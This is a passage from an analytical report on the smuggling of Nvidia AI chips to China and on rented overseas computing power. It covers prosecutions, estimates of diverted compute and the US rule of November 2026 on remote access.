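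Server makers have the same duties and know more about the buyer, including the delivery address and sometimes the data centre. Their margins are thin (Supermicro's has been around 10 percent), so they depend on volume, and a customer with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend can matter a great deal to them. A distributor may know only what its own customer writes on an end-user form. Invoices are a poor guide to where goods are shipped. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed 18 percent of its sales to Singapore but said it shipped less than 2 percent there.

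The third-country purchaser is usually the first party to know the real destination, and is the one that needs an American licence before sending the servers on. According to CNAS, some purchasers are shell companies that buy small numbers of chips from resellers, while others are working cloud companies that buy in bulk from server makers, install some of the servers and send on the rest. A cloud company is much harder to catch because an inspector will find a real data centre with servers in it.

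Brokers know both the seller and the buyer, and they profit from the difference in price. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. The technology news site The Information reported that one broker arranged an order of servers with 2,400 H100 chips for a Chinese appliance company, at a price of $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. The order was so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation, but Epoch AI still lists the chips as diverted.

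The last step, selling the chips within China, is the easiest because Chinese law doesn't forbid it. The CNAS researchers found 132 offers on three Chinese online marketplaces. If taken at face value, the offers implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the researchers warn that such data are probably unreliable.

Public institutions are among the buyers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of much larger contracts with companies that lacked credentials.

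### The Supermicro prosecution

The largest criminal case became public in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged three people linked to the Californian server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder and a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the three conspired from around October 2023 to divert about $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology to China without licences, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Supermicro is not a defendant.

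The servers' official buyer was a company in Southeast Asia, unnamed in the indictment. Prosecutors say the company couldn't have stored or used so many servers, and that brokers working closely with the defendants sent most of them to China. They also allege that the conspirators used decoy servers to mislead inspectors, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

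The $2.5 billion is the value of the sales to this intermediary. The indictment traces $510 million worth of servers to China, in April and May 2025. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. That fits the prosecutors' claim that most of them did, which they haven't yet had to prove at trial.

The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, as Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods. The plea is strong evidence that a smuggling scheme existed, but it doesn't establish who else took part. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial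 from November to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena.

An order for far more servers than the customer has room for is an obvious warning sign. The Commerce Department had put Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary on hold long before the indictment. If the charges are true, the seller's checks failed because people connected to the seller were helping the buyer pass them. Bapat and Kwon's model of sanctions depends on the same weakness in companies from the sanctioning country.

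### Megaspeed

Megaspeed has bought far more Nvidia hardware than the intermediary in the Supermicro case, and there are no reports that prosecutors have charged it. It was 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to state-backed investors, until it changed its name around March 2023, according to Cheong's *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance* (2026).

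Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. The hardware contained at least 136,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip used for AI. When Nvidia catalogued the servers at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. That left some 50,000, or 37 percent of the imports, unaccounted for.

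This applies a mirror comparison to a single company, and the gap likewise doesn't prove smuggling. Some chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't catalogue. Megaspeed could also have sold some to buyers allowed to have them.

Megaspeed denies the reports about its business and says no verifiable evidence supports them. In November 2026 it said that it took its duties under US export law extremely seriously and had cooperated with American inspections. It has hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its GPUs. Publishing the inventory could settle much of the dispute if investigators could match it against the sellers' records.

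The US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave their account of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which is still open.

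Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company, according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026). The chips may have been earlier orders that arrived late, or they may have come from another seller, since Megaspeed has reportedly bought from the server maker Aivres as well as from Nvidia. To cut off a customer, a chip designer also has to make sure that its server makers and distributors stop selling to that customer.

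American officials were slow to act as well. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its investigation of Megaspeed after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026). The Commerce and Justice Departments said they wanted to correct inaccurate reports but didn't specify which ones. Both accounts could be true if Commerce stopped its own investigation while the Justice Department continued.

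Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Megaspeed's supply. Tang reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. If so, the delay resembles the unenforced sanctions in Wei's model, where a government doesn't apply an existing restriction because it thinks doing so would do too much diplomatic damage.

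On 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia's decision, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars it from buying American-made semiconductors (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The listing covers seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which now need a licence for anything subject to US export rules. Officials will refuse applications by default.

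One of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion as grounds for the listings but did not say any had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). A government can cut off a company over such a risk with far less evidence than a conviction would require.

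Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The board reinstated him on 23 November, days after its chair had said it did not intend to, according to Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had acted unlawfully, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026).

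According to GeekRadar's *Nvidia brings Jensen Huang back as CEO while its board investigation continues* (2026), Nvidia's board is continuing its investigation, independent directors will oversee export controls, and the company is hiring a compliance chief who will report to a board committee. Huang's departure and return as CEO do not show whether Megaspeed's chips left Malaysia.

### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

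Singapore's police and customs service have been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers sent to Malaysia. In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence of any offence by Megaspeed's former chief executive, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They issued a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed continues.

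Singapore's company register shows that she left Megaspeed in November 2023, but the American departments described her as its chief executive in June 2025. A supplier that relied on this public record could not have known who ran its customer.

Singapore's government says it has no legal duty to enforce another country's export controls, so its prosecutors use domestic law. In February 2025 they charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about who would end up with AI servers. The case involved transactions worth $390 million. The minister for home affairs said that the investigation began with a tip-off and that the United States had made no request (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of media conference with Mr K Shanmugam*).

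In July 2026, Singapore brought further fraud and money laundering charges against individuals and charged four companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026). Three of the companies belong to the Aperia group. In November, Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

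Malaysia is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary sent AI hardware on to other countries. It has a legal basis to investigate because, since July 2025, companies have had to notify the government and get a permit before exporting American AI chips.

Neither government has protected these traders the way Dubai long protected its trade with Iran. Both probably have more to lose from diversion than to gain, since their large data centre industries need a steady supply of Nvidia chips. But their investigations started only after billions of dollars' worth of servers had passed through, and a fraud case requires showing that someone misled a supplier or customs.

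### Estimating how many chips got through

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI therefore modeled diversion and resale separately, and the two models should give about the same total number of smuggled chips. Many of the inputs are unknown, so the researchers gave each one a range of plausible values. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing from these ranges at random thousands of times to produce a range of totals instead of a single figure.

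The diversion model starts from a list of cases in indictments and news reports, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. In simplified form it works like this:

chips smuggled = chips in known cases × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that investigators or journalists have detected

If 150,000 of the 282,000 H100e reached China, and investigators and journalists have detected a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. It would be 1.5 million if they have detected 10 percent, and about 190,000 if they have detected 80 percent. These illustrative totals are close to the model's results, which have a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

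The range is so wide mainly because the detection rate is uncertain. Nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. It drew on estimates that authorities detect around 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. Its researchers argue that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling, because catching one repeat offender can expose years of past shipments.

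The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The researchers assume 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, and they generally assume that each seller handles between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. They estimate that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom a journalist could find, so they scale up the total to include the rest. For example, if 75 sellers moved 2,000 chips each, they would handle 150,000, and the scaled total would be about 183,000. Over both years the model gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

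Epoch AI then averaged the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined median is about 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the range because a high draw from one model is often averaged with a low draw from the other. The narrower range is justified if the models' errors are independent, but both rely on some of the same reporting. If a mistake affects both, the interval is too narrow.

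Dividing all known cases by one detection rate is also a problem because very large schemes may be easier to detect than small ones. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e, so scaling them up fourfold implies that several other schemes of that size remain hidden. If investigators have found all the largest schemes, half of the chips in these two cases arrived, and the smaller cases represent a tenth of all small-scale smuggling, the total would be about 400,000 H100e, which is within the interval but well below the median.

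Allegations don't provide a reliable minimum either. Epoch AI acknowledges that none of Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips may have gone to China. Only a small part of the list is based on admissions, such as the 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, according to a plea deal in a Texas case.

#### CNAS and ChinaTalk

Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. CNAS covered only 2024 and published a median of around 140,000 chips. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, extended that estimate to 2025. The table gives medians in H100e as Epoch AI reports them, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

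| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch AI and ChinaTalk differ more over which chips were smuggled than over how many. For the two years together, Epoch AI's median is 466,000 chips, 23 percent above ChinaTalk's 378,000, but its H100e figure is 47 percent higher. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, each of which does the work of more than one H100. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most popular and widely available model on the Chinese black market that year, which supports this assumption.

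The three estimates overlap, but that is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took parts of its resale model from CNAS. If CNAS overestimated how much a typical seller handles, the error affects all three estimates.

### Why public records show so few chips

C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 in trade data from Southeast Asia. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and were worth about $13.4 million in total. At the roughly $30,000 per chip that the Chinese universities paid, that would buy about 450 chips, less than 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

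Much of the difference comes from the method. C4ADS counted a chip only if a document named it, and companies that smuggle chips have good reason to describe them as something else. Some Chinese sellers told journalists they labelled shipments as tea or toys. The university purchases cover only about six months and leave out private companies, which are probably much larger buyers.

The trade figures also miss the kind of diversion that would matter most. A cloud company that imports 10,000 servers into Malaysia appears in the records as a legitimate buyer. If it later sends 3,000 of them to China under a false description, nothing in the records connects the two shipments. Investigations of particular companies uncovered the biggest alleged cases, and Nvidia's count at Megaspeed's data centres revealed more than searching customs data for "Nvidia" could have.

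C4ADS therefore offers good evidence that the routes exist but very poor evidence of how many chips pass through them. The models estimate the whole trade, but they depend on guesses about the part that nobody has seen.

### Shipments to Russia and Iran

Third countries have supplied AI servers to Russia too. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that the Indian pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August that year, for about $300 million. The server model holds eight AI chips made by Nvidia or AMD, so the shipments may have contained nearly 9,000 chips. Many of the servers had come to India from Malaysia. The shipments may account for part of the jump in Russia's imports of battlefield goods from India that summer.

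The US Treasury put Shreya on its sanctions list within days of the report, but the servers were already gone. A pharmaceutical company buying more than a thousand AI servers should have made someone in the supply chain suspicious, so the servers probably got through because nobody looked closely, rather than because the scheme was well hidden.

In the clearest computer case involving Iran, Supermicro pleaded guilty in 2006 to exporting motherboards there through Dubai and paid a $150,000 criminal fine. There is little public evidence of AI chips reaching Iran in large numbers. Demand may be low, or shipments may have gone unnoticed because American investigators and journalists have concentrated on China. A project that needed 10,000 chips would require only about 2 percent as many as Epoch AI thinks China received.

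### Do the controls still work?

CNAS concludes that smuggling has probably undermined the American controls significantly. It estimates that smuggled chips provided between 1 and 40 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent. Epoch AI's figure of a third is higher mainly because it includes 2025, when Epoch thinks smuggling roughly tripled.

Huang has gone further and called the controls a failure. In May 2025 he said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. Sun's guilty plea contradicts that, and Nvidia gains directly from looser rules. But Huang's main argument, which doesn't depend on smuggling, is that the controls have deprived American companies of their Chinese market and encouraged Chinese rivals such as Huawei to develop their own chips.

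Export controls can still work fairly well despite large-scale smuggling. The 660,000 smuggled H100e that Epoch AI estimates were a third of China's compute but only about 3 percent of the world's. Its figures imply that China had around 1.9 million H100e, including smuggled chips, or 8 to 9 percent of the world's stock. Even at the top of the interval, China's share would be only about 13 percent. Before the controls, Chinese customers provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's data centre sales, so they would probably have bought far more chips without the controls. The comparison is rough, partly because China itself began to restrict imports of one legal Nvidia chip, the H20, in 2025.

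Totals also overstate how much smuggled chips are worth to their users. Buyers pay a premium and can't count on warranties or a steady supply. Many deals involve a few hundred chips or fewer, and a developer can't easily combine 50 small purchases into one large training cluster. The alleged Supermicro scheme would be a serious exception if it delivered servers in bulk to a few customers.

Weak enforcement also makes it hard to know how well the controls could work. When CNAS published its study in 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, had a total budget of $191 million. The researchers calculated that smugglers' profit from three reported deals was probably more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according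 to the Commerce and Justice Departments. More prosecutions would raise the risk for middlemen, but a Chinese developer can also do without smuggling by renting chips that stay abroad.

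## Renting computing power abroad to a barred developer

A developer can rent chips abroad without ever taking possession of them. For example, its engineers in Beijing can log in to a data centre in Malaysia, send over code and data, and copy back the finished model. No restricted goods enter China, so customs officers have nothing to find. The lease can be an ordinary commercial contract in both companies' real names. Such leases were usually lawful until November 2026, so the host didn't need decoy servers or false labels.

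Renting also takes much less money up front. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per chip, renting 10,000 chips for three months would cost about $43 million. Buying them at $50,000 each, the price in the Chinese appliance company's reported order, would cost $500 million. The buyer would still own its chips after three months, but a developer that wants to train a single model may not need them. Rented chips also come with technicians and spare parts, which buyers of smuggled chips can't count on.

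Rented computing power is at least easier for the sanctioning state to have cut off than servers that have been sold. A provider can lock out a customer within minutes, but nobody can recall a server that has reached Shenzhen. However, a lockout doesn't undo training that has already happened. Once the customer has copied the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it can run the model on any suitable chips.

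### Who rents out the chips

The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, rent computing power to huge numbers of customers. In August 2024 Reuters found tender documents from 11 Chinese institutions that had sought restricted American technology through cloud services. Shenzhen University spent about $28,000, through an intermediary, on an Amazon account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. That pays for very little computing, but the big companies could supply far more. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, Aqib Zakaria asked all four major American providers what share of their capacity serves companies based in China, and none would tell him.

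Aolani, which rents computing power to ByteDance in Malaysia, is a neocloud, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI chips. A neocloud may depend on one or two big customers, so it can lose much of its business by turning down a Chinese one. Zakaria had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for access, but he couldn't establish how many neoclouds had agreed.

Some hosts equip a data centre for a single tenant. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. Such a tenant effectively gets its own data centre without owning the chips, and the operator can hardly claim not to know who is using them.

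Other users conceal their identity by renting through a subsidiary or a reseller. The Wall Street Journal described a Chinese company that rented about 300 servers in Malaysia through a Singapore subsidiary. When Singapore tightened scrutiny, the company registered a new firm in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was using much of a 15,000-chip data centre near Osaka, run by the Japanese company Datasection, through a contract with an intermediary. In such cases the operator may know who the real user is, suspect it, or not know.

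### ByteDance's chips in Malaysia

ByteDance uses chips in Malaysia that other companies own, because the 2023 rules require a licence to sell such chips anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China.

Aolani's planned expansion alone would give ByteDance computing power equal to about 80,000 H100 chips. ByteDance also uses a large Oracle cluster in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The cluster's size isn't public, and Zakaria calls it the biggest variable in his estimate of the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad.

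ByteDance needs such chips both to choose which videos TikTok shows its users and to develop AI models. The same servers can often do both, so someone who sees only the building or the lease can't tell what the servers are being used for.

### How much Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.0 million H100e remotely, more than they had from any other source. Zakaria added up four sources to get a total of 2.8 million:

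| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

If the median estimates are right, stopping all smuggling would have cut China's compute by about 16 percent, and stopping all remote access by about 36 percent.

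The figure for remote access comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, like the smuggling estimates. Zakaria listed the known clusters and gave each a range of possible sizes. The range is narrow for INF Tech, whose chip count is public, and wide for the Oracle cluster. He added ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia and for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia, based partly on tender documents. He then multiplied the sum to allow for clusters that nobody has discovered:

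remote compute = compute in known clusters × multiplier for undiscovered clusters

If the known clusters held 700,000 H100e, for example, a multiplier of 1.2 would give a total of 840,000 and a multiplier of 2 would give 1.4 million. The multiplier plays the same role as the detection rate in Epoch AI's smuggling model, and nobody has measured either one. The total may overstate how much capacity Chinese companies use, because it counts all the capacity they can reach, some of which is also open to other customers.

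Nick Corvino, a second ChinaTalk writer, independently estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. The agreement makes the total more credible, but it is little evidence of how much of the compute is rented. Zakaria claims only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

Without the remote capacity, Zakaria's estimate is about 1.8 million H100e, close to the 1.9 million that Epoch AI's figures imply. He took many of his chip counts from Epoch AI, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

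### Training a model from another country

Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending signals over a long distance. A reader correctly replied that latency shouldn't be a barrier, and added that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad probably matter more.

During training, thousands of chips continuously exchange intermediate results, and even small delays between them waste time. If all the chips are in Johor, this traffic stays inside the data centre, and the engineers in Beijing only have to send the data and instructions and collect the weights. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, 60 terabytes of text would take about 13 hours to send. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take less than half an hour to bring back. Latency would become a serious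 problem only if the developer tried to combine chips in Johor with chips in China for a single training run.

A developer can even use rented servers abroad without connecting to them remotely. In March 2025, the Chinese company with 300 rented servers sent four engineers to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding 80 terabytes of training data. They planned to carry the finished model's weights home the same way.

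China's data rules limit this practice but don't prevent it. Since March 2024 Chinese companies have needed a government security assessment before they send abroad the personal data of more than a million people, or any data that officials classify as important. This makes it hard to train abroad on Chinese customers' records, but large language models are trained mostly on public text and code. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest models in Southeast Asia. It said Chinese companies still customised models for Chinese clients at home, because they couldn't take the clients' personal data out of the country.

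A cap on AI training would therefore have to count rented chips in full. A banned project might face fewer obstacles than ByteDance does, since a government backing it could waive its own data rules.

### How the gap in the law opened

American export controls cover the movement of goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that these controls did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

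This gap mattered little until the first restrictions on AI chips in 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, introduced the headquarters requirement. The requirement stopped Chinese companies from getting round the controls by buying chips for their own data centres abroad, but left them free to rent chips from others, which in effect created a market for hosts like Aolani.

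In May 2025 the bureau warned cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train a model for use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning didn't apply to ordinary commercial models.

The Biden administration tried to limit overseas capacity as a whole. In January 2024 it proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. A year later it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the computing power that many countries could import. Each country's cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its cap by committing to protect the chips. The rule also listed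 requests from certain foreign companies for help training an advanced model as a warning sign for cloud providers.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which raised doubts even about the older headquarters requirement. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the announcement created an opening for chip sales to Chinese companies outside China, and that it is unclear how many chips reached them in the following year. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that such sales needed a licence, and its spokesperson said the requirement had been in place since 2023 (Tolomia, 2026). Both accounts may be right, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten the older requirements and the bureau hadn't explained which of them still applied.

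The guidance applied to chips destined for Chinese companies. It didn't cover renting out computing power, and it didn't require data centres to switch off chips they already had or stop servicing them.

By then American officials had started to regulate remote access to chips sold to China. A January 2026 rule that opened the way for some of these sales required each buyer to screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use (Federal Register, 2026). A Malaysian cloud company with better chips did not have to check who was logging in.

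Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. It had not become law when the administration acted on its own in November.

### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It still regulates the movement of chips, not remote access to them. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China,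 Russia and Iran. Officials will decide applications case by case.

Computing power is significant if it exceeds 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). To get a chip's TPP, multiply the trillions of operations it performs per second by the length of those operations in bits. By Nvidia's specifications, an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

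1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre can provide a Chinese company with about 760 H100s before the control applies. For B200s, at roughly 36,000 TPP each, the limit is about 330 chips, or fewer than five of the 72-chip systems that Aolani planned to install.

| Computing power | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| 758 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
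| INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips | 83 million | 7 |
| Diffusion Rule's basic cap for one country | 790 million | 66 |
| Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |

The threshold is low by the standards of leading AI labs. Developers usually train in 16-bit operations, which an H100 performs at about half its 8-bit speed. At 40 percent of that 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, some models released in 2025 took dozens of times more operations to train. But a university or a small company could still do serious work with that much computing power.

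The rule also covers changes after a sale. If a Malaysian operator installs chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese company more than the permitted amount of computing power, it then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a tenant's computing across several sites if it runs them as a single system.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Those that do neither will "face future export restrictions". This threatens their supply of new chips but imposes no direct penalty, so it will worry a growing cloud company far more than an operator that already has all the chips it wants.

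The bureau's legal position on older leases is less certain. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule contains several contestable assertions about whether earlier deployments were lawful. Operators that relied on the 2009 opinion have a good argument that their deployments were lawful.

#### Five countries and two exemptions

The separate licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies no matter who will use the chips. Companies based in the United States are exempt if someone in the transaction reports the shipments (monthly, according to Stan). Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one.

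This exemption doesn't apply to the control on remote access. Oracle can ship chips to its own data centre in Johor without a licence if they are for American or Malaysian customers, but it needs one if it knows ByteDance will use more than the threshold amount.

The remote access control exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. The bureau considers these systems less of a threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore keep renting as many chips as it needs for TikTok's recommendations.

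The new control appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States, since a domestic sale involves no export, re-export or foreign transfer. Stopping a Chinese company from renting computing power from a data centre in Texas would therefore require a different rule, though American officials could inspect that data centre without asking another government.

### First reactions

Malaysia and Singapore have publicly accepted the rule, and Malaysia told its data centres to comply. A few days before the rule came out, Malaysia had said it would not let itself "be used to get around export controls", according to Tang. It has a lot of business to protect, as CNA reports that it has attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021.

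Singapore was more guarded. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that its ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies and discussing with American officials how local companies could keep "trusted access". They also said Singapore doesn't condone companies using their association with it to evade other countries' export controls. But relations between Singaporean and American investigators are strained, and Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help its inquiries, despite repeated requests.

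Cloud companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether the rule would count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Separation might make compliance easier to check, because each pool would have a known size and set of tenants, but it might also help an operator keep each pool just below the threshold.

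Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, the Beijing lab behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. This implies a delay of around six months per release. Moonshot's forecast may be wrong, and the lab is unlikely to lose all access while it can apply for licences or rent below the threshold. But the forecast suggests that even a complete loss would slow Moonshot rather than stop it.

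### Where the rule relies on honest reports

Officials can check a new shipment to Malaysia before it leaves, because the buyer now needs a licence unless it is American. Once the chips are running, oversight is much harder because only the operator knows how much capacity each customer gets. The rule makes data centres investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership, but a firm with three local directors and an offshore parent can pass if the operator is careless or doesn't want to find out who owns it.

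The recommender exemption depends on the tenant's honesty as well. ByteDance could lease 20,000 chips for TikTok and use some of them to train a language model at night. The operator might notice, since demand for recommendations rises and falls with the number of people online, while a large training run keeps its chips busy for weeks. But companies also train their recommender systems, so constant use is weak evidence of a language model. Telling the two kinds of training apart reliably would require access to the software or to records of what it did.

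The bureau has a similar problem with reports from American companies. It can check a company's reported shipments against Nvidia's sales, but it has no independent record to check the company's account of who used the chips. ChinaTalk recommends requiring cloud companies to report their Chinese customers, which would at least let officials compare the companies' reports with one another.

Tracking chips wouldn't stop a barred developer from renting computing power abroad. Tang reports that senators have proposed having the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them. A tracker could reveal that a server declared for Johor had reached Shenzhen, but it wouldn't detect a rental, because a rented server stays where its owner said it would be.

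The Bureau of Industry and Security has to enforce the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen. The bureau's small staff will now have to check leases around the world as well as shipments.

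Even if every host is honest, the total amount of computing power a developer has rented might stay hidden. Suppose a Chinese lab rents 700 H100s from each of 20 unrelated companies. No company exceeds the threshold, so none needs a licence. Each knows only about its own 700 chips, so only the lab knows that it has 14,000. The lab would struggle to combine them for one large training run, because the connections between the data centres are too slow, but it could still use them to serve customers, run experiments or generate training data for a model it trains elsewhere.

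## What a supplier would gain and lose by serving a sanctioned AI project

A reseller that diverts AI servers to a barred buyer often has to pay for them before it knows whether they will arrive. Suppose it buys them for *C*, and the buyer will pay *R* on delivery. With probability *q*, officials seize the goods on the way and the reseller earns nothing. With probability *d*, investigators catch the reseller later and it pays a penalty *F*. On average it earns:

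expected profit = (1 − *q*)*R* − *C* − *dF*

Setting this to zero and solving for *q* gives the break-even seizure rate, the share of its shipments that the reseller can afford to lose:

break-even *q* = 1 − (*C* + *dF*)/*R*

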